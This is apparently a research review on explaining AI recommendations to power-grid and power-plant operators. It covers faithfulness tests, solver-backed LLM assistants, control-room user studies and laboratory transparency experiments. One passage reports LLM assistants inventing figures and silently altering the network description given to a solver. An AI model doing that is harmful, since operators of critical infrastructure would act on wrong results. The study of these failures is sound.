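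On a test grid with 300 connection points, the exact methods answered none of 200 questions within ten minutes. A faster method, which uses past schedules to rule out combinations that never occur, answered all 200, taking 6.6 seconds on average and 29 at most. But it can miss the smallest change that would alter the decision. On a 30-point grid, the changes it found averaged 21% of peak demand, while the smallest possible changes averaged about 6%. An engineer who read one of those answers could conclude that altering the decision would take a much larger change than it does.

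Fritz and Bukhsh were thinking of generator owners and regulators who ask the operator to justify a decision, and they did not run a test with operators. Britain's grid operator already publishes the actions it took in its balancing market, with its reasons and the alternatives it dismissed. A counterfactual about demand is less useful to an operator on shift, who usually can't change demand to suit the generator.

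In the power-line example, G3's 250 MW would have been enough if the line had carried 525 MW or less. But the controller might still have chosen G2, and it might never choose G3. The only way to find out is to run the controller on the altered situation.

### Simulating the action

Simulation needs no access to the controller's workings. The software copies the current state of the grid, applies the proposed action to the copy, calculates the flow on every line, and compares the results with the limits. It can then remove one line at a time to see whether the grid would survive a further failure.

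To compare actions fairly, simulations should differ only in the action taken. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) starts every simulation from the same state just after an outage. The first action is to do nothing in one simulation, shift generation in another, and reconnect a line in another. No further action follows in any of them, and the later changes in demand and generation are the same, so any difference in the outcome comes from the first action.

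This makes simulation good evidence about consequences, within the limits of its data. If the grid model still includes a line that went out of service this morning, the simulation will give a precise but wrong result. A before-and-after display also usually covers only one step, so it would not show if an action that clears the overload now used up the reserve the operator needs in an hour.

### Testing faithfulness

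Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the controller's choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it by what the model does, which may differ from what a person would do with the same inputs. Engineers therefore can't judge faithfulness by whether an explanation sounds sensible.

Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to a compressor controller that was still incompetent after only five rounds of training. SHAP nonetheless produced a clear ranking of the controller's inputs, with the load of one compressor above pressure. The researchers concluded that such rankings are informative only once a controller has learned to do its job. But the ranking may have accurately described a bad controller. In that case it was informative, because anyone who knows compressors would see from it that something was wrong.

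Most tests alter the inputs and compare the controller's response with what the explanation predicts. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses the two standard versions. In a deletion test, the software replaces inputs with neutral values, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and measures how far the output moves. In an insertion test, it starts from neutral values and restores the inputs in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should move faster than it would with a random order. The ranking passed both tests on 30 sales series, but a tool used in a control room should meet a higher standard than beating a random order.

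A stricter measure, infidelity, checks the size of each change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives it as the average, over many alterations of the inputs, of

(predicted change − observed change)²

The scores for the power line do poorly on this test. G2's spare capacity has a score of 30, which would mean that the controller would move 30 MW less if the capacity returned to its typical 40 MW. It would actually move 60 MW less, since its action would fall from 100 MW to 40 MW, so the squared error is 900. The error for the flow is the same, with a predicted change of 70 MW and an actual change of 100 MW. Yet these are exact Shapley values, and they pass another common test because they add up to the full 100 MW. The effect of each input depends on the other, and a single score for each input cannot describe that. A supplier who reports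 that an explanation is "faithful" should therefore say which test was used.

The result can also depend on the neutral value used to replace an input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that changing this value can change which explanation method performs best, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. If a test replaces a power line's flow with zero, the controller may respond as though the line had disconnected. Using last week's average avoids that but can create a combination of flows that no real grid could have. Earlier work cited in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) showed that altering inputs separately can put a model in conditions absent from its training, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal operation. Unlike people in most fields,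 grid engineers can avoid this problem by creating the altered situation in a simulator, where they change generation and demand so that every flow stays possible.

Another check, used in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), is to randomise parts of the model and compare the explanations before and after. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the model had learned. A further test is to make small changes to the inputs. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found that SHAP values for a neural network in an energy system were highly sensitive to such changes. On a control-room screen, the ranking of the most important inputs could change even though conditions at the plant had barely changed. The explanation might be at fault, or the controller's own decisions might be that sensitive to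 small changes.

An explanation can match every past decision and still be wrong. Suppose that in training, the line overloaded only when G1 was producing more than 600 MW, and the controller learned to react to G1's output instead of the line's flow. The rule in the table ("if the line is above 500 MW...") would match every decision in the records, and engineers would find it persuasive because it is what they would do themselves. But if an outage elsewhere pushed the line to 540 MW while G1 was producing 450 MW, the controller would do nothing. More records of normal days would not expose the error. Engineers would have to simulate an overload with G1 at low output, which they have little reason to do if they already find the rule persuasive.

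### Language-model assistants that call a power-flow solver

Large language models can put any of these explanations into sentences and answer follow-up questions. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the model interprets the engineer's question and chooses a tool, a conventional solver does the calculation, and the model writes up the result.

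Language models answer questions about a grid much more accurately when they can use a solver. Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026), in *VeraGrid-Agent*, gave seven models 150 multiple-choice questions about a small grid, with four options each. The models got 41–49% right without a solver and 97–100% with one. Eight of the 1,050 answers given with a solver available were wrong, and in seven of those the solver had run correctly but the model misused its output. Typical mistakes were confusing the power a generator supplied with the power it had to hold back, or calculating a line's losses from one end only. The newest models may do better unaided, but there is little reason to rely on that when a solver is already available. However, every question had one correct answer in the solver's output, and no operators took part. Choosing actions is harder. Ravichandran (2025), in *Toward An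 Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, found that early assistants struggled to run a simulated grid in steady conditions.

An explanation can also contain correctly calculated numbers that don't answer the question asked. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid in which the language model can't write numbers into its answers. It refers to results by label, and separate software fills in the values with their units and times. Without these controls, only 39% of the same model's answers had numbers that the underlying results fully supported. With them, every number in every answer had support, but the assistant still used the wrong data source, date, hour or count in 11 of 310 runs. For example, it answered one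 request for forecast demand with forecast generation. Each answer ends with a line giving the source and settings used, which an operator could read to catch such an error. Mylonas and colleagues plan to use a control-room simulation to test, among other things, whether operators would do so.

The model can also change the problem before it reaches the solver. *PFAgent* (2026) cites evidence that general-purpose language models writing code for power-flow studies invent technical details and silently alter the description of the network. The solver then gives an accurate answer for a network that differs from the real one.

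For the overloaded line, an assistant might write: "Moving 100 MW from G1 to G2 brings the line down to 490 MW, within its 500 MW limit. The controller chose G2 because it is the cheapest unit available. The action is safe." The solver established the 490 MW figure, provided that the assistant gave it the right grid and the right action. The limit came from a database. The calculation did not include cost, so the stated reason for choosing G2 is a guess unless the controller's records contain it. The evidence also doesn't establish that the action is safe, because the solver checked only one state of the grid and perhaps a list of single failures.

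*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes stories that rationalise an outcome from evidence that someone can test. Fluent text mixes the two in the same paragraph and tone. Software can check part of such text. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) compares the assistant's answer with the simulation results after the model has written it. This catches an invented voltage, but probably not an invented reason for the controller's choice, because there is no simulation result to compare it with. A display could instead show the solver's results and the model's commentary in separate panels, and give a reason for the controller's choice only when it comes from the controller's logs or from a method that engineers have tested on that controller.

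## Studies with operators in utility control rooms

Few of the researchers who built those explanation methods tested them with operators. The studies that did involve utility staff are small, most with fewer than a dozen people, and mainly record whether operators could use a tool and how much they liked it. These studies are therefore better at showing what a display lacks than whether it improves decisions.

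### GridOptions at TenneT

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses GridOptions, the tool that shows several plans for preventing congestion. The plans change connections inside substations to redirect power away from a line that would otherwise overload. The software searches for effective plans that differ from one another, so the operator has real alternatives. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, class it as evaluative AI because the operator makes every decision. They recorded operators using the tool and described 20 steps from the first overview to the switching action.

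| Steps | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Decides to check the next day for congestion, opens the tool, decides which day and version of the data to use, and loads it |
| 5–6 | Looks at an overview of the default plan and finds the hours with congestion |
| 7–10 | Decides to look closer, opens a detailed table, sees which lines or transformers exceed their limits, and compares their loading |
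| 11–12 | Decides that action is necessary and adds the tool's alternative plans to the overview |
| 13–14 | Compares the plans and picks the best |
| 15–18 | Decides to look closer at that plan, opens its detailed table, and checks the loading of lines and transformers under it |
| 19–20 | Opens a drawing of the substation and sees the exact switching actions |

Only step 4 changes the data. The other clicks select views of results that the tool has already calculated, so an operator with a different plan can't use the tool to evaluate it.

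All eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, took part one at a time in the control room. In the first round they answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed everything without help, two needed help only with the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often, but nobody failed a task. Three of the operators then did a second round, in which they carried out a few broader tasks in their own way and rated the tool's workload and usability. The researchers chose two of them because they had done very well in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. They chose the third, who had done less well, to see whether that made a difference.

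On scales from 0 to 100, task success averaged 90, usability 91.7, workload 0 (lower is better) and trust in AI tools 69.2. The three operators in the second round followed the path the designers expected, with almost no variation between them. The task-success score covers every current user, so it represents them well. The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence because two of the three people scored were among the tool's best users. A workload of zero also suggests the tasks were easy and unhurried. The moderate trust score reflects the operators' limited experience with AI, their differing needs for transparency and their neutral attitude toward relying on AI.

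No task included a faulty recommendation, so the trial could not measure overreliance or whether the operators would catch an error. An operator who accepted every plan without thinking could have followed the 20 steps just as closely. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest testing for overreliance.

An operator could notice a bad plan at some points along the path. In steps 15 to 18, the operator looks at the loading of individual lines under the chosen plan. But those figures come from the tool, so if the forecast behind them is wrong, both the plan and the check will be wrong. In steps 19 and 20, the operator sees the switching actions, which an experienced person can judge independently. Operators sometimes skipped these two steps because they already knew which actions the plan required. Skipping them saves time when the plan is familiar, but the operator may miss an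 unusual action in a plan that only looks familiar.

The study also had no comparison. Nobody used a version with a single recommendation, so the scores can't show that having several plans helped.

### From a day ahead to real time

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two control-room sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud. Their decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how predictable the situation was. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when the forecasts disagree, but little time to solve the problem once it is clear in real time.

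The researchers derived three ways of working from this. A day ahead, when it is too early to commit to a plan, the operator compares forecasts and asks whether a plan that works for one would work for another. With some hours left, the operator builds a plan in stages and needs to see how much congestion each stage leaves and how complicated the plan is becoming. In real time, after an unexpected outage, the operator needs one plan quickly. The operator would narrow the search, for example to one region and a five-minute limit, then choose a plan that holds even if something else fails.

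An explanation written for one of these moments may be of little use in another. Knowing that a plan works in three of four forecasts is valuable the day before, but once the line is overloading, the operator knows which forecast came true. Koster and colleagues also propose that, after the operator adopts a plan, the tool keep recalculating it as forecasts change and raise an alert when it becomes less effective, which a one-off explanation cannot do.

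The think-aloud sessions support the general pattern, but the three designs are the researchers' proposals. They built a prototype screen but did not report testing it with operators. The evidence comes from the same company as the GridOptions evaluation, so agreement between the two studies doesn't show that their findings apply to other utilities.

### ACAT at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

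In 2022, Wenskovitch and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested ACAT, a prototype meant for decisions closer to real time. It recommended what to do if the loss of a line or transformer would push the grid outside its limits. An algorithm worked out a series of actions to return the grid to a stable state, and a neural network checked whether those actions would cause new violations. The operator then saw a list of the actions and where to take them.

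The pilot had one participant, who solved seven problems on a simulated grid, with and without ACAT, over three days. The researchers timed each solution and scored it by its remaining violations and the amount of change it required. They also measured heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises, gave the participant questionnaires on workload and trust, and held a short interview after each problem.

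The participant took longer with ACAT on four of the seven problems. On one of them, an overload after the loss of a transformer, the participant made more checks with ACAT and took almost twice as long, despite having already solved the same problem without it. Both solutions removed every violation, but the one with ACAT was better because it changed the grid about half as much. The participant still trusted ACAT less than the printed operating procedures, as on most of the other problems.

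Besides substation names in place of bus numbers, the participant needed several things that ACAT did not provide:

- **Advice that matched normal practice.** ACAT often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and too seldom recommended raising generation. It did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations. The participant solved every problem without cutting anyone off.
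- **Figures needed to carry out the advice.** When ACAT recommended cutting off load, it left out information such as reactive power, the part of the power flow that engineers use to control voltage.
- **A track record.** The participant had seen too little of ACAT beforehand to know how often it was right, and did not feel comfortable relying on it.

Explaining how the neural network worked would have provided none of these. Wenskovitch and colleagues also doubt that more transparency is enough to build trust.

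The participant reported that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than solving the problem without it, and avoided the tool on many of the problems. When checking takes that long, ignoring the tool is reasonable, even though it counts as underreliance whenever the tool is right. Making recommendations quicker to check would help, but telling operators to trust the tool more would only make them check less.

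The times are hard to interpret because the trial had only one participant. They tended to fall over the three days with or without ACAT, probably because the participant was learning the grid. The participant's questionnaire ratings of workload were nearly the same with and without ACAT, but the heart measurements suggested that ACAT made about half of the problems more demanding. The GridOptions workload score came from a questionnaire alone and could have missed such a difference.

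### Explaining faults at a power plant

Operators at the Boxberg coal-fired power station in Germany often have to work out what has gone wrong before they can decide what to do. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, presents a dashboard to help with this, built using ten years of data from a 900 MW unit. A neural network trained to reproduce the plant's sensor readings from normal operation reproduces abnormal readings less accurately, so a large error indicates an anomaly. The dashboard produces five kinds of explanation from these errors and the alarm log.

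| Explanation | How the software produces it | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each sensor | Ranks sensors by the size of their errors | Highest rating from all five; helps them decide where to send a colleague |
| Actual and expected trend | Plots a reading beside the network's reproduction of it | Mostly "absolutely helpful"; the comparison now takes many manual steps |
| Related alarms | Lists the alarms that occurred during the anomaly | Helpful; saves searching through the control system |
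| Similar past anomalies | Groups anomalies with similar patterns of error | Helpful, especially if someone has already found the cause |
| Written summary | Fills in a text template from the other results | No ratings, because the researchers added it after the interviews |

The researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators in September 2023 and then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people with 40 years at the plant, and all found the dashboard very helpful.

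The Boxberg operators preferred the ranking of sensors, although a ranking of inputs was the least useful explanation for the overloaded power line. The tasks are different, since the grid engineer had to judge a proposed action, while a Boxberg operator has to decide where to look for a fault. A colleague who goes to the coal mill can then see or hear whether something is wrong there. However, the sensor with the largest error is not always close to the fault. A blocked mill, for example, might disturb temperatures further along more than any reading at the mill.

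The expected trend has a similar weakness, because it is only the network's estimate of normal behaviour. The operators named start-ups, shutdowns and changes in coal quality as common sources of anomalies. If the plant enters a legitimate state that was rare in the training data, the dashboard may compare its readings with the wrong standard.

The operators rated the explanations without using them to diagnose a fault, so their ratings are evidence of what they expected to find useful. Dix and colleagues did not measure whether the dashboard helped operators find faults faster or recognise false alarms.

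The operators agreed that AI should alert them to anomalies but never act on its own. They were also wary of a button for marking an alert as false. If one colleague habitually pressed it, retraining on that feedback could make the system stop showing real anomalies.

### Separating the model from its explanation

The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, a European project with 15 partners that ran from May 2022 to April 2025 and covered industries such as power, mining and paper. The project's lessons appear in its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, which includes the Boxberg results and so isn't independent evidence for them.

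One of the guidebook's main findings is that designers see the model and the software that explains it as separate, but operators often don't. The guidebook gives no figures for this. If it is right, an error in one could easily affect how operators judge the other. An operator who sees a single system may reject a correct recommendation because the explanation software ranked an irrelevant sensor first. It is more dangerous if a sensible-looking explanation leads the operator to trust a model that is wrong. The EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the model's performance and the explanation's accuracy separately. A utility that collects complaints from operators would need to make the same distinction, since "it got that wrong" could refer to either the model or the explanation.

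The guidebook also notes that operators think in terms of causes, while rankings of inputs often reflect correlations. In a pulp mill, a change to the process can take hours to have a visible effect, so a reading that moves with the output now may have little to do with what caused the output to change. During evaluations, operators tended to talk about the process, and the guidebook advises researchers to steer them back to the model's output. But this tendency suggests that operators treat an explanation mainly as information about the plant.

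Useful information could also be hard to understand because of how it was displayed. In trials of a forecasting tool for a mining process, some participants understood a band showing the uncertainty of a prediction better than others did. Seeing how colleagues had handled similar situations helped, but drawing the old trends over the current ones could be confusing. So a utility that requires a tool to show uncertainty or past cases also has to check that its own operators read the display correctly.

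### Competing for the operator's attention

An operator has to read an explanation alongside everything else they use. *Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness & Critical Decision Making* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026), a Monash University report for Australia's science agency CSIRO, examined this at AEMO, which operates the power system in eastern and southern Australia. Two AEMO staff wore eye-tracking glasses during three one-hour training scenarios. Each had seven screens, and the scenarios involved 28 applications. During one two-and-a-half-minute alarm investigation, one participant used four applications in ten windows and switched between them 14 times, about once every 11 seconds.

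The participants also worked hard to find the right procedure, and one AEMO procedure is about 170 pages long. The displays had different layouts and used at least 15 contrasting colours for data and five for backgrounds. An explanation in a separate window would give operators one more thing to find and match with the rest. Goodwin and colleagues suggest instead that when an operator investigates an alarm, the system should open the relevant procedure at the right step and show why it chose that step, leaving the operator to confirm any action. The few AEMO staff who ranked the recommendations gave the same high priority to this one and to explanations for two specific uses of AI, grouping related alarms and searching procedures. They rated explanations for AI in general slightly lower.

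Both participants rated mental demand at 6 or more out of 10 in every scenario, while the three TenneT operators rated the workload of GridOptions as minimal. The difference suggests that a trial in a quiet session may reveal little about how well a display works during a busy shift, though the tasks were too different to show that one control room is harder than the other.

Goodwin and colleagues held a workshop with ten AEMO staff, who were interested in AI help with handovers, alarms and procedures as long as people kept oversight. Their guidelines on explanations, such as showing uncertainty and giving a summary before the details, come from published research. They did not test any explanations with operators.

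Operators elsewhere have similar reservations about adding more tools. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators saw automation as essential because a more volatile power system needs more active balancing. But they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, and past experience with too many tools and outdated systems made them hesitant.

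*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), an earlier thesis, describes one of the changes behind these concerns. Nordic grid operators had activated a type of reserve power mainly by telephone, and were moving to software that could activate it automatically. An operator who makes the call knows which reserve they have used and why. With automatic activation, the system has to provide that information, especially if generation suddenly drops and the operator has to work out whether a fault, the weather or the automation caused it. The thesis calls for research into the transparency of automated systems, but its survey of attitudes can't establish what those systems should display.

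### Needs that recur, and how far to trust them

Several needs came up at more than one site, while others rest on a single tool or person.

| Need | Where it came up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less searching and fewer separate tools | AEMO, Boxberg, Nordic grid operators | Eye tracking at AEMO; interviews and a survey elsewhere |
| Familiar names for equipment | Pacific Northwest, Boxberg | Interviews with one and five people |
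| Evidence that the tool is reliable | Pacific Northwest, Nordic grid operators, EXPLAIN sites | Stated concerns |
| Control over the final decision | Boxberg, AEMO | Stated preferences |
| Different information as real time approaches | TenneT | Two think-aloud sessions |
| A choice between several plans | TenneT | One tool, with no comparison |
| Recommendations that match normal practice | Pacific Northwest | One person |

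The need for less searching has the best support, because it came up in separate organisations and the evidence includes what people did as well as what they said. The need for familiar names has less support, but they are easy to provide. At Boxberg, experienced control-room operators could read the standard equipment codes, but newer staff going out into the plant might not be able to, so the right label depends on who reads it. The need for several plans is less certain, since TenneT's operators may have liked GridOptions for other reasons.

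One participant who has to translate bus numbers is enough to show that a display needs substation names, but a small sample can't show how common an opinion is. If only 55% of all power-plant operators would call the Boxberg dashboard helpful, all five people in a random group would still say so about one time in 20. The five at Boxberg were not chosen at random, and they had just seen a presentation by the dashboard's developers. TenneT employees also helped evaluate TenneT's own tool. People may be kinder to a tool when its developers are asking the questions. Pacific Northwest's researchers published mostly unfavourable results about a tool from their own laboratory, which makes those results easier to believe.

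Stated preferences matter for adoption, because operators are unlikely to open a tool they dislike. But preferences are much weaker evidence of whether a tool improves decisions. The ACAT participant reached a better solution with a tool they distrusted, and operators could just as well like a tool that makes their decisions worse.

TenneT could learn more from the eight operators it already has by mixing faulty plans with sound ones. If each operator judged five faulty plans, the study would produce 40 decisions on faulty plans. If the operators accepted half of them, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, and wider if some operators were consistently more careful than others. The estimate would be too imprecise to compare two similar explanations, but it would show whether the operators catch most errors or only a few.

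## Laboratory experiments on the content and form of explanations

Laboratory researchers can mix wrong recommendations with right ones, have people make many decisions, and count how many right and wrong recommendations they accept, which the researchers in the control rooms did not do. But they usually have to rely on students or people paid a small fee to take part in web experiments, and on tasks that a newcomer can learn in under an hour.

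### A choice between two vehicles

For several years, psychologists at the University of Western Australia have used versions of one task to study how much information to show. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. Each vehicle has three scores, for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and lower scores are better. Each mission weights the three scores differently, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. A map shows conditions such as rain or traffic, which raise or lower a score if they lie on a vehicle's route.

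An automated adviser recommends one of two vehicles, and the participant accepts the recommendation or chooses the other vehicle. With low transparency, the participant sees only how much weight the adviser gave each score. With high transparency, they also see the two vehicles side by side, with the adviser's figure for each score, the conditions it took into account, and how much it added or subtracted for each condition.

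The adviser can miss a condition or miscalculate its effect, and high transparency makes both mistakes visible. If there is rain on a vehicle's route but no rain symbol above its travel time, the adviser has missed the rain. Participants can't simply reject the advice whenever they find a mistake, because some mistakes are too small to change which vehicle is better.

In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. The adviser was right 75% of the time.

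| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Sensitivity rose, so the extra information did more than make the students more willing to accept recommendations. They were also quicker and found the work slightly easier. But almost all of the improvement came from accepting more of the right recommendations. The students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones, even with the adviser's mistake on the screen. They may have found it easier to confirm a correct calculation than to notice that something was missing from one.

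The adviser may also have been useful only with the high-transparency display. In 20 practice missions without advice, the students chose the right vehicle 83% of the time. They did so on about 83% of missions with the low-transparency adviser and about 87% with the high-transparency one. The practice missions came first, when the students were still learning, so this comparison, if anything, overstates the adviser's benefit.

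Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments on this task. On average, higher transparency led people to accept more correct advice, increased their sensitivity, made correct decisions faster and reduced workload. It did not lead them to reject more wrong advice, and it increased their bias towards agreeing. The pooled result is more informative than the two newest experiments alone, neither of which found a reliable overall change in sensitivity. But all six experiments used almost the same screen, so they show that the effect is repeatable on this task, not that it is general. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a broader meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which found a large improvement in accuracy, a medium improvement in speed and greater dependence on the automation.

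Higher transparency can also go with more agreement with wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it lowered both the rejection of wrong advice and sensitivity. In a 2023 experiment with 193 participants, Gegoff and colleagues gave some people an adviser that was fully correct on 65% of missions and others one that was correct on 90%. With high transparency, people accepted 24% of the weaker adviser's wrong recommendations and 35% of the better one's. With medium transparency, they accepted about as many of the better adviser's errors (33%), so the detailed display did not cause the problem, but it didn't prevent it either, perhaps because people with a good adviser stopped reading the details closely. The evidence is fairly weak because each person with the better adviser saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. If the finding is right, it matters to utilities,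 which would normally put a tool into service only once it was reliable.

### Showing the working, with and without a recommendation

Every participant in those experiments received a recommendation, so the results cannot show whether people would use the information better without one. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested the information both with and without a recommendation. Their 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated those scores.

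Recommendations helped students choose the right vehicle more often (89% of the time, compared with 85% without) and make correct decisions faster (16.1 seconds, compared with 17.4). Extra information reliably improved accuracy only alongside a recommendation. However, its effect did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so this doesn't establish that information needs a recommendation to be useful.

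After each mission, the students also had to judge whether the system's information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. This difference gives some support to the worry that a recommendation makes people examine the evidence less, on which Miller's case for evaluative AI rests. But it is only one percentage point, much less than the gain in accuracy from having the recommendation.

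More surprisingly, students who saw the working as well as the final scores took less time to make a correct decision (15.7 seconds) than those who saw only the scores (19.9 seconds), and they reported less workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the simple graphics. Another likely reason is that students with the working could compare it with the map, while those without it had to redo the calculation to check a score. If so, a longer explanation can be quicker to use than a short one. In the power-line example, "540 − 40 − 10 = 490 MW" is longer than "490 MW", but an engineer who knows the sensitivities can check it at a glance.

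### Confidence scores

In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw how confident the adviser was. "Highly confident" meant the advice was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The researchers explained this in training.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 26% | 36% |
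| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't. They took longer over doubtful advice and accepted less of it, which shows that they used the labels. But the labels only changed how readily they accepted advice, not how well they told right advice from wrong, and gains on one kind of mission cancelled losses on the other. Students also made no better use of the high-transparency display when the adviser's confidence was lower.

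One reason may be that advice with a 60% chance of being right is still more likely right than wrong, so the label alone was no reason to reject it. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on pilots in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Confidence information did reduce those pilots' acceptance of wrong advice, although some rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. A confidence label is probably most useful when its lowest level means that the advice is more likely wrong than right.

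A confidence score can also influence people when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The researchers had selected claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A utility would therefore need to compare a tool's confidence scores with its past results before showing the scores to operators.

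### Letting people choose how much to see

If operators differ in how much they want to know, a designer could let them choose the level of transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025, in the experiment with 73 students described earlier and in a second one with 88. The students chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though they did not have to wait for it. In the first experiment, 12 students never chose it and four always did. Letting students choose did not improve accuracy compared with either fixed level.

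The students in the first experiment tended to choose high transparency on missions they found difficult. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, and the others 3.9. But they chose it about equally often on high-risk missions (40%) and low-risk ones (37%), although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. This fits poorly with the theory of when to check, because a larger possible loss should justify more checking. The bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, so the risk may not have felt serious. An operator who could lose a transmission line may behave differently, but a designer shouldn't assume that operators will open a "more detail" panel when the stakes are highest.

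### Written reasons

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. Even before such models were common, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested newer explanations on 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. With written reasons, people accepted 75% of the right advice, up from 70% without them. They accepted 62% of the wrong advice with reasons and 60% without, which is not a reliable difference. Accuracy improved only because people agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right.

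Some participants also saw separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. These increased acceptance of right advice by about as much as the written reasons did, but they also raised acceptance of wrong advice from 58% to 64%. The researchers had selected the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People followed the advice more when they saw the verdicts agree, but seeing them disagree did not make people follow it less.

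It is reasonable to be reassured when two independent sources agree. In ordinary use, agreement may well mean the advice is right, and the participants had little reason to think otherwise. But sources can also agree because they share an error. A grid tool might show that its forecast and power-flow calculation both support an action when both depend on the same faulty meter. Operators would need to know whether two checks use different data before counting the second as extra evidence.

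The format of an explanation affects how persuasive it is. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave an answer and could then switch to the AI's. Text and bar charts persuaded people to switch to right answers more often than highlighted words or no explanation did. This was true mainly of people with no experience of AI, and when they were shown text, they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with experience of AI were harder to mislead, but text also persuaded far fewer of them to switch to right answers (51%). A plant operator new to AI might resemble either group, since knowing the plant gives them other grounds for doubting the AI.

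The effect of an explanation may also depend on what the AI advises. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article, describes an experiment in which evaluators screened ideas with an AI's help. Written explanations made them particularly likely to follow advice to reject an idea, including advice that an expert panel considered wrong. If operators react similarly to well-argued advice to take no action, a trial that counts only actions will not detect the effect.

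### Evidence that people can inspect

Warren and colleagues compared three displays for checking claims. One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 73% | 36% |
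| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the level of certainty | 71% | 32% |

None of these differences is statistically reliable. Explaining uncertainty may have made people slightly more cautious about everything, but it would take a larger experiment to tell. The documents seem to have mattered more. Participants named them as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. People who were given no reasons were also more likely to open all the documents (83%) than people in the other two groups (55% and 57%). So the written reasons replaced some of the checking but did not measurably increase overreliance.

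Showing the documents in the same window probably helped. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. Staff at AEMO already switch between many windows, so the same evidence could have much less effect if they had to look for it in another application.

Evaluative AI goes further by leaving out the recommendation. Its best result so far comes from the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the same work, adds that people paid more attention to the evidence and less to their own background knowledge than with the other displays. This was probably sensible for people guessing the prices of unfamiliar houses, but it could be harmful in a control room, where the operator's background knowledge may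 be the only thing that exposes an error in the tool's data.

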